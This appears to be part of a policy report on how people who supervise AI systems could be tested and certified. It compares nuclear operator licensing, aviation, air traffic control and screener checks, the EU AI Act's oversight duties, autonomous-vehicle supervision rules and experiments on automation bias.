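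Most of the numbers for designing a scenario are targets, such as two to four abnormal events and one or two major transients. A chief examiner can approve a scenario that misses these targets but must explain why in writing. The only fixed number is a minimum of two critical tasks per scenario. Each candidate must also meet individual minimums over the whole simulator test. A new reactor operator must deal with at least four instrument or component failures and two major transients, and must take manual control at least once when an automatic function fails.

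That last item is the closest to overseeing an AI system. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) lists examples such as a reactor that fails to shut itself down when it should, or a standby pump that fails to start when the main one stops. Checking that an automatic function has worked properly does not count towards the quota, because the examiner needs to see the candidate do something.

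Scenario writers also try to include equipment that still works, but less well than it should. NUREG-1021 suggests starting a small leak in a steam generator tube and letting it continue, to see how the crew allows for it in their later work. Sudden failures are often less informative, because operators can do little but watch. An examiner of AI overseers could do the same, for example by making a system slightly less accurate for an hour before it fails outright.

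The NRC tries to keep the test unpredictable. Every scenario must be new or significantly modified, with at least two events that did not appear in the plant's previous two licensing examinations. Examiners may not reuse a scenario on a later day, and the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* rejects a suggestion to allow this if candidates sign confidentiality agreements. The same early sign also shouldn't always lead to the same failure. If a small tube leak always led to a ruptured tube, candidates would learn to prepare for the rupture as soon as they saw the leak.

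But operators in a simulator test know they are being tested. NUREG-1021 advises against long gaps between events because operators in an examination expect something to happen, and waiting causes them undue stress. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a crew would notice a failure in the fourth hour of an uneventful night shift.

### Giving a critical task a limit

A critical task needs four elements. Something must prompt the crew to act, such as an alarm or a step in a procedure. The plant must respond in a way that shows the crew whether their action, or their failure to act, is making a difference. Success must be possible in that scenario. Finally, the task must have a measurable standard with a limit, so that all the examiners agree on what counts as failure.

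The limit is the easiest part of a standard to get wrong. NUREG-1021 gives "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" as a bad example. It specifies when to start the pump but not when it is too late, so an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet the standard.

Where possible, examiners take the limit from the plant's engineering. They might use the point when the plant loses a safety function, the point when the crew would have to switch to a different emergency strategy, or a time limit from the plant's safety analysis. If none of these fits, the chief examiner and the plant can agree on a reasonable time.

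Some of those agreed times had little justification. For the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), staff audited 14 operating tests and found 27 critical tasks with this second-best kind of limit. Six of the limits were times with no obvious basis, and for two of those the only recorded justification was that management had agreed. The auditors also found two critical tasks that nobody could fail. In one, the crew had to act before completing a certain step in the procedure, but the scenario didn't let them complete the step until they had acted.

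Experienced examiners working from a detailed manual made these mistakes, and employers writing their first tests for AI overseers should expect to make more of them. An easy safeguard is to have someone try to fail each critical task before any candidate attempts it.

Understanding and observing cannot be critical tasks, because an examiner has no objective way to measure them during a scenario. Instead, if a candidate does something unexpected or fails to do something expected, the NRC examiner asks why after the scenario and records the answer. This serves the same purpose as "freeze and probe", though a candidate's memory of a busy hour may be unreliable.

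### Grading the walkthrough and the simulator test

The walkthrough consists of 15 tasks for most candidates and 10 for reactor operators upgrading to a senior licence. To pass, candidates must complete 80 per cent of the tasks, which is 12 of 15 or 8 of 10. Each task has a defined end state, such as a diesel generator running at a stated load. In some tasks, equipment fails partway through and the candidate has to find another approved method. A candidate who misses an essential step still passes the task if they correct the mistake without harming the plant.

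These tests are short. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, a candidate with a 70 per cent chance of completing each one would pass the 15-task version about 30 per cent of the time and the 10-task version about 38 per cent of the time. The shorter test is easier to justify because the candidates who take it already hold a licence.

In the simulator, the examiner grades each candidate on several competencies, such as operating the controls and communicating with the crew. Each competency consists of a few *rating factors*, which start at 3 points and lose points for errors:

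| Type of deficiency | What it means | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The candidate fails a critical task | 3 |
| Significant | For example, the candidate causes an avoidable reactor shutdown, or an unplanned power change of more than 10 per cent | 2 |
| Other | The candidate falls short of a procedure or another set standard | 1 |

Communication errors carry a smaller penalty, and the first one under each rating factor carries none. The competency grade is a weighted average of its rating factors. To pass, a candidate needs a grade above 1.8 in every competency and no more than one critical deficiency. The communications grade can be lower, as long as it is above 1.0 and all the others are at least 2.0.

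A single critical deficiency can still fail a candidate. It reduces one rating factor from 3 to 0, so if that factor has weight w and the others are perfect, the competency grade is 3 × (1 − w), which is above 1.8 only if w is below 0.4. Whether one critical deficiency fails a candidate therefore depends partly on which rating factor the examiner assigns it to.

The NRC's limit on critical deficiencies is a softer version of the must-pass rule because it allows one miss. Suppose a candidate is responsible for six critical tasks and has a 95 per cent chance of completing each. This person would pass about 74 per cent of the time if no misses were allowed, and as much as 97 per cent of the time if one were. Allowing a miss also helps weaker candidates. Someone with an 80 per cent chance at each task would pass 26 per cent of the time under the strict rule and up to 66 per cent of the time under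 the NRC's. Examiners can still recommend failing a candidate for a single error with serious safety consequences, regardless of the total score, if NRC headquarters agrees in writing.

Examiners count a candidate's errors even when a colleague corrects them. If a candidate reaches for the wrong switch and a crewmate intervenes, the examiner grades the candidate on what would have happened without the intervention. Crews are meant to catch each other's mistakes, but the licence belongs to one person, who may later work with a less alert crewmate. The same reasoning applies to AI overseers who work in pairs. Testing a pair shows how the two perform together, but whether either could do the job with a different partner has to be assessed separately.

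The grading also discourages false alarms to some extent. Senior candidates lose points for declaring working equipment inoperable, and examiners can add a critical task after the scenario if a candidate creates a new danger by acting unnecessarily. However, a controlled power reduction made as a precaution does not count as a significant deficiency. The NRC has in effect decided which false alarms to penalize, and an employer of AI overseers would need to do the same.

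Between April 2022 and June 2024, 99.7 per cent of candidates passed the operating test and 97.5 per cent passed the written examination. In 75 operating tests, each taken by about a dozen candidates, the NRC recorded 27 significant deficiencies and 11 critical ones, or about one critical deficiency for every 80 candidates.

The pass rate may be high because the test is too easy or because plants send only people who are ready. The second explanation is plausible, because candidates train for a long time, plants commonly give them a practice examination first, and an employer has to certify that each one has completed the training. The pass rate alone can't show which explanation is right. It does mean that the results will rarely surprise an employer and are of little use for comparing one licensed operator with another, which the NRC doesn't intend them for.

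The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), known as Part 55, allows a nuclear operator candidate who fails to apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second denial and two years after each later one, and every new application must describe the extra training the candidate has had. These waits make it much harder to pass by luck after repeated attempts.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

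The NRC sets the pass mark at 80 per cent for both the written examination and the walkthrough. It says it keeps the mark fixed for consistency and public confidence, and adjusts the questions to suit it. Examination writers aim for questions that 70 to 90 per cent of candidates will answer correctly, and try to produce an examination on which a barely qualified candidate would score at least 80 per cent. In the Angoff method, by contrast, experts first judge how hard the questions are and then calculate the pass mark from those judgements.

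The NRC reasonably denies that its 80 per cent pass mark is arbitrary, because the people who write the questions use judgement to set their difficulty. But the number is a convention. An employer who copies it would also need to control the difficulty of the test, which matters more than the number.

The simulator test's pass mark of 1.8 has less support. It is 60 per cent of the maximum grade, and the grading instructions give no reason for choosing it or for counting a critical deficiency three times as heavily as an ordinary one. These numbers help examiners record their judgement consistently, but there is no sign that anyone derived them from risk.

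Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects that a pass mark of 80 per cent allows more operator error than the plants are designed to withstand. American reactors must be able to withstand any single failure, and an industry design standard from 1981 counts an operator's error as one such failure. Yet the NRC licenses people who get up to a fifth of the questions wrong, and over the previous decade the average score had never exceeded 90 per cent. Operators would probably do worse in a real accident, under stress and without a year of revision.

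Lochbaum opposes a higher pass mark, arguing that requiring 99 per cent would only lead examiners to set easier questions. He concludes that designers should build reactors that can tolerate more than one human error.

One reply is that a score of 80 per cent in an examination doesn't mean an operator will get one action in five wrong in the control room, because exam writers deliberately choose questions that some candidates will miss. A stronger reply is that the NRC grades critical tasks separately, and a candidate with two critical deficiencies fails the simulator test, however good the other marks are. The NRC introduced that rule in Revision 12, several years after Lochbaum's article. Before then, critical errors lowered a candidate's score, but two of them did not automatically mean failure.

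The reply rebuts the charge that the NRC would license someone who repeatedly gets the essentials wrong. It doesn't fully answer Lochbaum, because a candidate can still miss one essential action and receive a licence. The NRC relies on the rest of the crew and the plant's design to cope with that error. An employer whose AI overseers work alone, with no other safeguard against their errors, has less reason to pass a candidate who misses an essential action.

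### Requalification and the 2026 rule

Section 55.59 of Part 55 requires every licensed operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. If an operator fails, the NRC can demand proof of further training before that person returns to licensed duties. To keep a licence active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

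Unlike the first examination, requalification tests use critical tasks in the simulator mainly to judge the crew as a whole. Their content is also more closely tied to the topics operators covered in the training cycle, although NUREG-1021 says that the examination should not be limited to those topics. A pass is good evidence that operators have absorbed their recent training, but weaker evidence that they can handle failures the training left out.

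In 2026 the NRC added Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors, including new designs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* still requires operators who hold individual licences at these plants to complete a full requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails it, or doesn't finish it, must stop licensed work until they have had any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The main change is that each plant proposes its own examination methods and pass criteria, which the NRC must approve.

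Part 53 goes further for self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which are designed to handle accidents without relying on their operators. Those operators work under a general licence instead of individual ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets no maximum interval between their examinations. The plant must propose an "appropriate periodicity" and its own pass criteria, and the NRC must approve both. The rule on removing people who fail is the same.

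The rules give no reason for 24 months. It looks like an administrative convention, and it happens to match the interval for operators' medical examinations under Part 55. The newer approach could produce better reasons, because a plant that wants a different interval will have to justify it. But plants could also keep 24 months because it is the easiest interval to defend. The rule sensibly gives plants more freedom in testing their operators when they depend on them less in an emergency. By the same logic, an overseer who is the last safeguard on an AI system should face the strictest testing.

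### Making the simulator match the plant

Part 53 requires a simulator with enough scope and fidelity for operators to learn and demonstrate the skills they need. The simulator's models must replicate the plant's most recent fuel load, because a reactor behaves differently as its fuel changes. Operators must also be able to complete important manoeuvres on it without exceptions to the procedures, allowances for the simulator's faults, or departures from the approved scenario.

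The plant must keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use and retain the results for four years or until newer results replace them. It must promptly correct any discrepancy or explain why it doesn't matter. The NRC can see a list of any test failures that are still uncorrected when an examination takes place.

NUREG-1021 also bars scenario authors from altering the simulator's model to make a scenario more dramatic, for instance by adding extra heat to the core. If the simulator shows physically impossible readings, the examiners stop the scenario. They may speed up slow processes to save time, but they should tell the crew. The NRC worries that unrealistic events will teach operators the wrong lessons.

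By analogy with the fuel-load rule, an AI simulator should run the same version of the system that the overseer will supervise. The ban on impossible events is harder to apply to AI. Engineers know enough about how water and steam behave to recognise a simulated leak that breaks the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for how an AI system fails. Replaying recorded failures, as Waymo does, avoids the problem but leaves out new kinds of failure. Even nuclear simulators have gaps. The second impossible-to-fail task in the NRC's audit depended on coolant-flow instabilities that the reviewer doubted the simulator could reproduce.

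### Pilots, controllers and screeners

Airline pilots face more frequent checks. Under US rules for scheduled airlines, a captain must pass a proficiency check at least every 12 months and complete either a check or an approved simulator course at least every six months. For other pilots, both intervals are twice as long. The check covers a set list of manoeuvres, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. If a pilot fails one, the examiner may give some training on the spot and let the pilot try again. A pilot who still fails may not fly for the airline until they pass a new check. This training is a sensible way to keep pilots in practice, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of lasting skill.

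European licence checks set numerical limits for many manoeuvres. With all engines working, pilots should generally stay within 100 feet of the right height and five knots of the right speed. These limits resemble those of a critical task, although examiners make allowances for turbulence and the aircraft's handling. Meeting them is weak evidence that a pilot would notice when an automatic system had gone wrong. Pilots can also rehearse a fixed list of manoeuvres, so a pass may overstate how well they would cope with a surprise.

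The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, set out *evidence-based training* for pilots in 2013. Analysts had compared data from accidents, incidents, routine flights and training, and concluded that much recurrent training still reflected accidents in early jets. In the European version, pilots complete six simulator modules over three years. In each module, they are evaluated, then practise manoeuvres, then train in realistic scenarios. Instructors grade competencies such as situational awareness and workload management, usually on a five-point scale. Some topics appear in every module and others only once in three years, depending on how much practice the data suggest pilots need.

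This is the best-reasoned schedule described here, because evidence determines how often each topic comes up. Sessions still take place about every six months, much as before. A separate American scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program, also lets airlines change how often they train. It starts with a training cycle of up to 24 months, which an airline can apply to extend to 36 once it has shown that its programme works. Employers of AI overseers could likewise start with a short interval and lengthen it only when the records justify it.

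Air traffic controllers in the European Union need an endorsement for the particular unit and position where they work. It lasts up to three years, and renewing it requires refresher training and an assessment of competence. Controllers who go more than 90 days without working the position cannot go straight back to it. In the practical assessment, an assessor judges whether the controller is competent, without using a numerical pass mark. For a new endorsement, the assessor must watch the candidate handle real traffic, and can use a simulator for procedures that don't arise that day. This is a good combination because assessors can see ordinary performance in live work and test rare events in the simulator.

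The EU also requires airport X-ray screeners to be recertified at least every three years. Screeners take a standardised image test, and recertification also depends on an evaluation of their performance at work by their employer or the authorities. Between certifications, they need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, unless they do enough of their work on machines that insert artificial threats into the images. The public regulation gives no pass mark. Secrecy is understandable, because smugglers could use a published detection rate to estimate their chances, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is reasonable. In the United States, the law requires a yearly evaluation of each screener, and anyone who fails an operational test must have remedial training before returning to that task.

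Nearly all the fixed intervals in these rules are multiples of six months, which makes training easier to plan. Skills in four such different jobs are very unlikely to fade on the same schedule, so the intervals probably don't reflect how quickly people lose them.

### The rules side by side

| Job | Form of test | Pass threshold | Interval | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators, first licence | Written examination, walkthrough and simulator | 80% in the first two; in the simulator, normally above 1.8 out of 3 in each competency and no more than one critical deficiency | Once | New application after two months, then six months, then two years |
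| US reactor operators, requalification under Part 55 | Written examination and operating test | 80% in the written examination and walkthrough when the NRC conducts them; critical tasks for the crew in the simulator | Operating test yearly; full programme within 24 months | Further training, with proof if the NRC demands it |
| Individually licensed operators under Part 53 | Proposed by the plant, approved by the NRC | Proposed by the plant, approved by the NRC | At most 24 months | No licensed work until retrained and retested |
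| Generally licensed operators under Part 53 | Proposed by the plant, approved by the NRC | Proposed by the plant, approved by the NRC | "Appropriate periodicity" | No operator duties until retrained and retested |
| US airline captains, standard rules | Set manoeuvres, mostly in a simulator | Satisfactory performance of each required manoeuvre | Check every 12 months; check or simulator course every six | No airline flying until a new check is passed |
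| European airline pilots, evidence-based training | Simulator evaluation, manoeuvres and scenarios | Minimum grade in each competency | Six modules in three years | More training and assessment before normal flying |
| EU air traffic controllers | Assessment of practical skill, with refresher training | Assessor's judgement | At most three years | No independent work in that position |
| EU airport X-ray screeners | Image test and evaluation of work performance | Not public | At most three years | Loss of authorisation, normally within three months |

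## What is required of people who supervise AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on supervising AI systems, requires people to oversee high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. It lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, but it doesn't require anyone to check that they can do it, whether with an operating test like the NRC's or in any other way.

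### Articles 14 and 26

The Act divides the work between a system's *provider*, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
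- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary, how to measure it or how often to check it.

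Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months. In that time, someone who handles 200 outputs a shift, one in a thousand of them faulty, would see about 24 faults. If somebody later works out which outputs were faulty, that is enough to identify a very poor overseer but too few to distinguish a good one from an average one. A deployer who wants to compare test scores with performance at work should therefore keep the logs for longer.

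Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 would be easy to test. An examiner can watch whether a candidate notices an anomaly, reads the output correctly, overrides it and stops the system. The agent in Novi had to take much the same steps when the car sent a query about the school bus. Automation bias is the exception, because the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how hard that requirement is to enforce. Someone who can explain automation bias may still approve a wrong output at the end of a long shift, so an examiner would need to test behaviour rather than awareness.

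The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Even here, the Act doesn't require either person to pass a test.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a real ability to override the system, and that regulators can verify this ability no better than customers can. Regulators can see that a deployer assigned someone and trained them, but that is poor evidence that the person can override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

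Bauer is right that training records are weak evidence, but too pessimistic about regulators. NRC examiners routinely verify ability by giving candidates a fault and watching what they do. An AI regulator could do the same if it had the staff and the legal power.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the systems in Annex III, which covers stand-alone uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

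The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to everyone who provides or deploys AI, not only to high-risk uses. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

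This is reasonable for an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but employers may mistakenly assume that the lower standard applies to those overseers too.

Another change lets the Commission limit certain duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 14, where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a deployer might still have to appoint a competent overseer for a product whose provider had been excused from some of the design rules that make oversight easier.

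### What the draft standards cover

Companies usually comply with EU product law by following *harmonised standards*, technical standards that the Commission has formally recognised. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

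The contents list from DIN divides oversight into three kinds of work: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening in response to alerts, and monitoring continuously. Each kind needs a different test. An examiner can test reviewers by giving them a batch of old decisions that includes some errors. When testing people who respond to alerts, the examiner has to measure how quickly and how well they act. Continuous monitoring takes the longest to test, because a realistic test includes hours in which nothing happens.

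The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias. Its heading is the most promising in the document, but the clause shares a page with those on awareness of automation bias and interpreting outputs, so it can hardly contain a detailed test method. Only the part about remote biometric identification has a separate clause on competency requirements for reviewers.

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's notice of the same draft, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft could still affect overseers indirectly. VDE, a German engineering association, expected the standard to have providers state competency requirements for overseers in the instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so if a provider included a minimum test result, it might become binding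 on every customer.

That may be the most likely way for a pass threshold to gain legal force in the EU, but Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, and a deployer could argue that this includes deciding how to assess staff. A provider may also be reluctant to set a demanding threshold that makes its product harder to sell.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, had also reached the draft stage. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of its comment period. Its title describes it as guidance, so it is unlikely to require employers to test the people who monitor AI systems.

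### Checklists and tests

Auditors will have to decide what to accept as proof of effective oversight. Langer and colleagues expect auditors' methods to fall between two extremes. At one end, the auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the right arrangements exist. At the other, overseers monitor the system for a set period while someone records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the system's decisions properly.

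Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them. However, a checklist has no natural end. An auditor could add items on the overseer's skills, shift length and screen layout, and then break each into smaller items.

Langer and colleagues point out that testing requires people who know how to design and interpret studies of human behaviour, and that one study is seldom enough for a reliable conclusion. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. These requirements would be hardest for small businesses to meet.

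The objection that testing people is too expensive is strongest for research into how to design oversight, such as comparing several kinds of explanation to see which helps people most. Testing one person on a finished system costs much less. To show with 95 per cent confidence that someone detects at least 90 per cent of faults, the person must catch all of 29 faults. If one output in ten is faulty, that means checking 290 outputs, which takes just under five hours at a minute each.

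Creating realistic faults and agreeing on the right answers is the expensive part, but a provider could do this once for all its customers. Spain's AI supervision agency proposes something similar in a non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). Providers would build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs, using data like those it will handle in service. The deployer would run this mode before launch and again as a training exercise, and analyse how people respond.

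One of AESIA's examples is a system that recommends insulin doses. In forced error mode it proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. This is a good test item because it covers detection, interpretation and intervention, and a doctor can't pass it just by being suspicious.

It is also a fairly easy one, since the system has flagged the abnormal values too. The guide also describes a more dangerous fault, in which a broken sensor misreads the patient's blood and the system recommends a dose based on that reading. A doctor who sees only the false reading cannot tell that it is wrong. A test with this fault would show whether the doctor thinks to ask for a second measurement, and it might also show that the screen should provide one.

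AESIA recommends evaluating what people have learned from their training and paying special attention to training when a new version of the system arrives. It gives no pass mark or fixed interval. It also recommends that the forced error mode work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution is sensible with insulin, but it means people will usually know when they are being tested.

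The objection about context is harder to answer. Langer and colleagues note that an overseer of automated vehicles may need to stay vigilant for hours, while someone who oversees hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning. Even two hospitals with the same software can have different patients and equipment. A provider's set of faults won't cover all of this, so deployers would have to add their own cases. These differences are a reason to test locally. They are a problem for checklists too, which are easy to reuse across workplaces largely because they measure so little about each one.

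People also define effective oversight differently. Gaube and colleagues define it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The overseer can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A simulator test can measure the first two directly. To measure the third, an examiner also needs to know how well the person and the system perform separately.

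Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a checklist with every box ticked gives a clear result, so it would never trigger a test, even if the overseers were missing most of the faults. Where the overseer is the last safeguard against serious harm, the test should come first.

### Supervisors of driverless cars and drones

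The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the EU regulates through separate transport laws. Transport law is also where governments have come closest to certifying individual overseers.

California has regulated the people who supervise self-driving cars for longer than most places. Its 2018 rules required companies testing cars with a driver on board to train that driver in the automated system's capabilities and limits, and in recovering from hazardous situations. For cars with no one on board, companies had to train their remote operators and certify that the training was sufficient. The state did not examine either group itself.

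The state replaced these rules in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant since driverless testing began there. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that it sets licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Including assistants is an improvement, because their answers also affect what a car does. But the driving licence and completed course required to start the job don't measure how many of the software's mistakes a person will catch.

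Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The law therefore does not rely on a person to spot the car's mistakes in time. For cars with no responsible person on board, a licensed company must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act sets no examination, pass mark or retest interval for the company's remote staff. It leaves the detailed licence conditions to later regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

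Germany has put more emphasis on formal qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely deactivate a driverless car or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. Under the 2022 ordinance, as first issued, this person needs an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. The car must detect when it is reaching its limits, alert the supervisor and be able to stop safely without help. An engineer may well understand an alert better than most people, but a degree is weak evidence that someone can notice a fault that triggers no alert.

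The British and German laws are consistent on this point. If the car has to detect its own failures, there is less reason to test whether a remote person can. But a car doesn't request help with a hazard it has missed. Even when it does request help, the person can give the wrong answer, as in Austin, so a test of remote staff should include misleading scenes as well as obvious emergencies.

Drivers in test cars have a harder task, because they are there to catch the failures the software misses. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes guidance (J3018) on testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads, which addresses how companies should select, train and manage these drivers. The guidance is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding, and it does not set a minimum share of failures a driver must catch.

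American drone rules show how regulators may test individuals less as automation increases. Someone who flies a small drone commercially under the existing Part 107 must score at least 70 per cent on a 60-question knowledge test, then complete online training every 24 months. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108 for highly automated drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A flight coordinator would monitor the flights, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation. Neither would need a federal pilot certificate, and their employer would be responsible for training them.

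There is a good argument for letting employers design their own tests. A multiple-choice test about airspace has little to do with supervising a fleet that mostly flies itself, and the employer knows its own system best. The NRC's Part 53 also allows this, but the NRC must approve the tests. Without a similar approval requirement, two drone companies could give the same job title to people with very different abilities.

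### Commercial credentials

Professional associations have begun to sell credentials in AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions and need a score of 300 to pass, on a scale from 100 to 500. To keep the credential, they complete continuing education every two years but do not have to retake the examination. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, has a multiple-choice examination called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised auditing qualification.

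Both credentials test knowledge, which suits the people they are meant for, who write policies or audit systems and need to know the rules. They become a problem only if a deployer presents one as proof that an overseer is competent under Article 26, because a candidate could get full marks without ever having looked at a faulty output. Waymo's internal certification tests are closer to what an overseer needs.

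### No published minimum detection rate

No regulator, standards body or professional association appears to have published a minimum rate at which supervisors must detect AI failures. Existing thresholds are either pass marks for knowledge examinations or standards for other jobs, such as the EU's confidential standards for airport screeners.

A single required detection rate for every AI system would be hard to defend, because the rate needed depends on how often the system fails. If an employer tolerates undetected failures on 0.1 per cent of outputs, then under the risk formula supervisors need to detect 50 per cent of failures for a system that fails on 0.2 per cent of outputs, and 98 per cent for one that fails on 5 per cent. A universal requirement of 90 per cent would be too strict for the first system and too lenient for the second.

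It would make more sense to regulate how deployers set their pass thresholds. A regulator could require each deployer to state the rate of undetected failures it tolerates, derive a threshold from that rate, and report both detection and false alarm rates from a test with enough faults to estimate them reliably. The regulator would then approve the threshold or send it back, much as the NRC does under Part 53. The regulator would need staff who can judge the quality of a test, and the EU has had trouble even getting its national AI authorities set up.

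## Experiments on training people to recognise failures

AESIA suggests that deployers use a system's forced errors for training as well as for testing. The assumption is that people who have seen a system fail will be better at noticing the next failure. Researchers have tested this mainly on engineering students supervising a simulated plant and on airline pilots. The assumption holds up fairly well, but practice with one kind of failure does little to prepare people for another.

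### A simulated spacecraft

Several of the experiments use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated assistant then raises an alarm, identifies the fault and proposes a repair.

The supervisor can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each of these appears only after a click and disappears after ten seconds. Checking therefore takes a little effort, as in most jobs, and the researchers have a record of everything each person looked at. Participants also do small chores, such as writing down a reading every minute.

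If the assistant raises no alarm when something breaks, a supervisor who relies on it will miss the fault, which psychologists call an *omission error*. If it names the wrong fault, the supervisor will order the wrong repair, a *commission error*. People who oversee AI face both problems. A driverless car may not register a hazard, and a diagnostic tool may give a low score to a scan with a bleed.

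### Practice with missing alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, but later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by themselves. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic assistant, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the assistant then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had spotted faults.

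In the 100-minute test that followed, the assistant handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. That fault was missed by 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missing alarms in training. The students with that experience had also been more watchful before the earlier faults, when nothing seemed wrong, clicking for information about 19 times a minute, against 14 for the others.

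The warning can't explain the difference, because everyone heard it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The percentages match eight out of ten people and two out of eleven. With a group that small, the true miss rate after this training could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. An employer can expect such training to help, but not necessarily to cut misses by three-quarters.

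When the assistant missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. By then, the students who had only heard the warning had also experienced a missing alarm, and they had apparently learned the same lesson from it. The benefit of the training was a better chance of catching the first failure. That hardly matters in a simulation, but it matters a great deal if the first failure is a car driving past a school bus.

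### Practice with wrong advice

For the last fault in the same test, the assistant raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the students, 74 per cent ordered the wrong repair, and those who had practised with missing alarms did no better than the rest. In training, this group had seen the alarm fail, but every diagnosis they saw had been correct.

The same laboratory had earlier found the reverse pattern. As Bahner and colleagues recount, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look for faults any more than other students did when no alarm was showing. People seem to judge each function of an automated system separately. This is sensible, since a tool can be good at one thing and bad at another, but it means trainers have to cover each function.

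Another team tested whether people retain the lessons after a week. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an assistant that either was fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone supervised the system for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the assistant that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The groups also trusted the assistant to different degrees after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

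Wrong advice may be harder to resist because it gives people an explanation for what they are seeing. Someone who notices an odd pressure reading must look for a cause, unless they already have a diagnosis to fit it to. Whatever the reason, an examiner should score the two kinds of failure separately. If a test contains ten faults that the AI system fails to report and ten wrong recommendations, a candidate who catches all of the unreported faults but only six of the wrong recommendations scores 16 out of 20. That would meet an 80 per cent pass mark, even though the candidate followed bad advice four times in ten.

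### How much exposure people need

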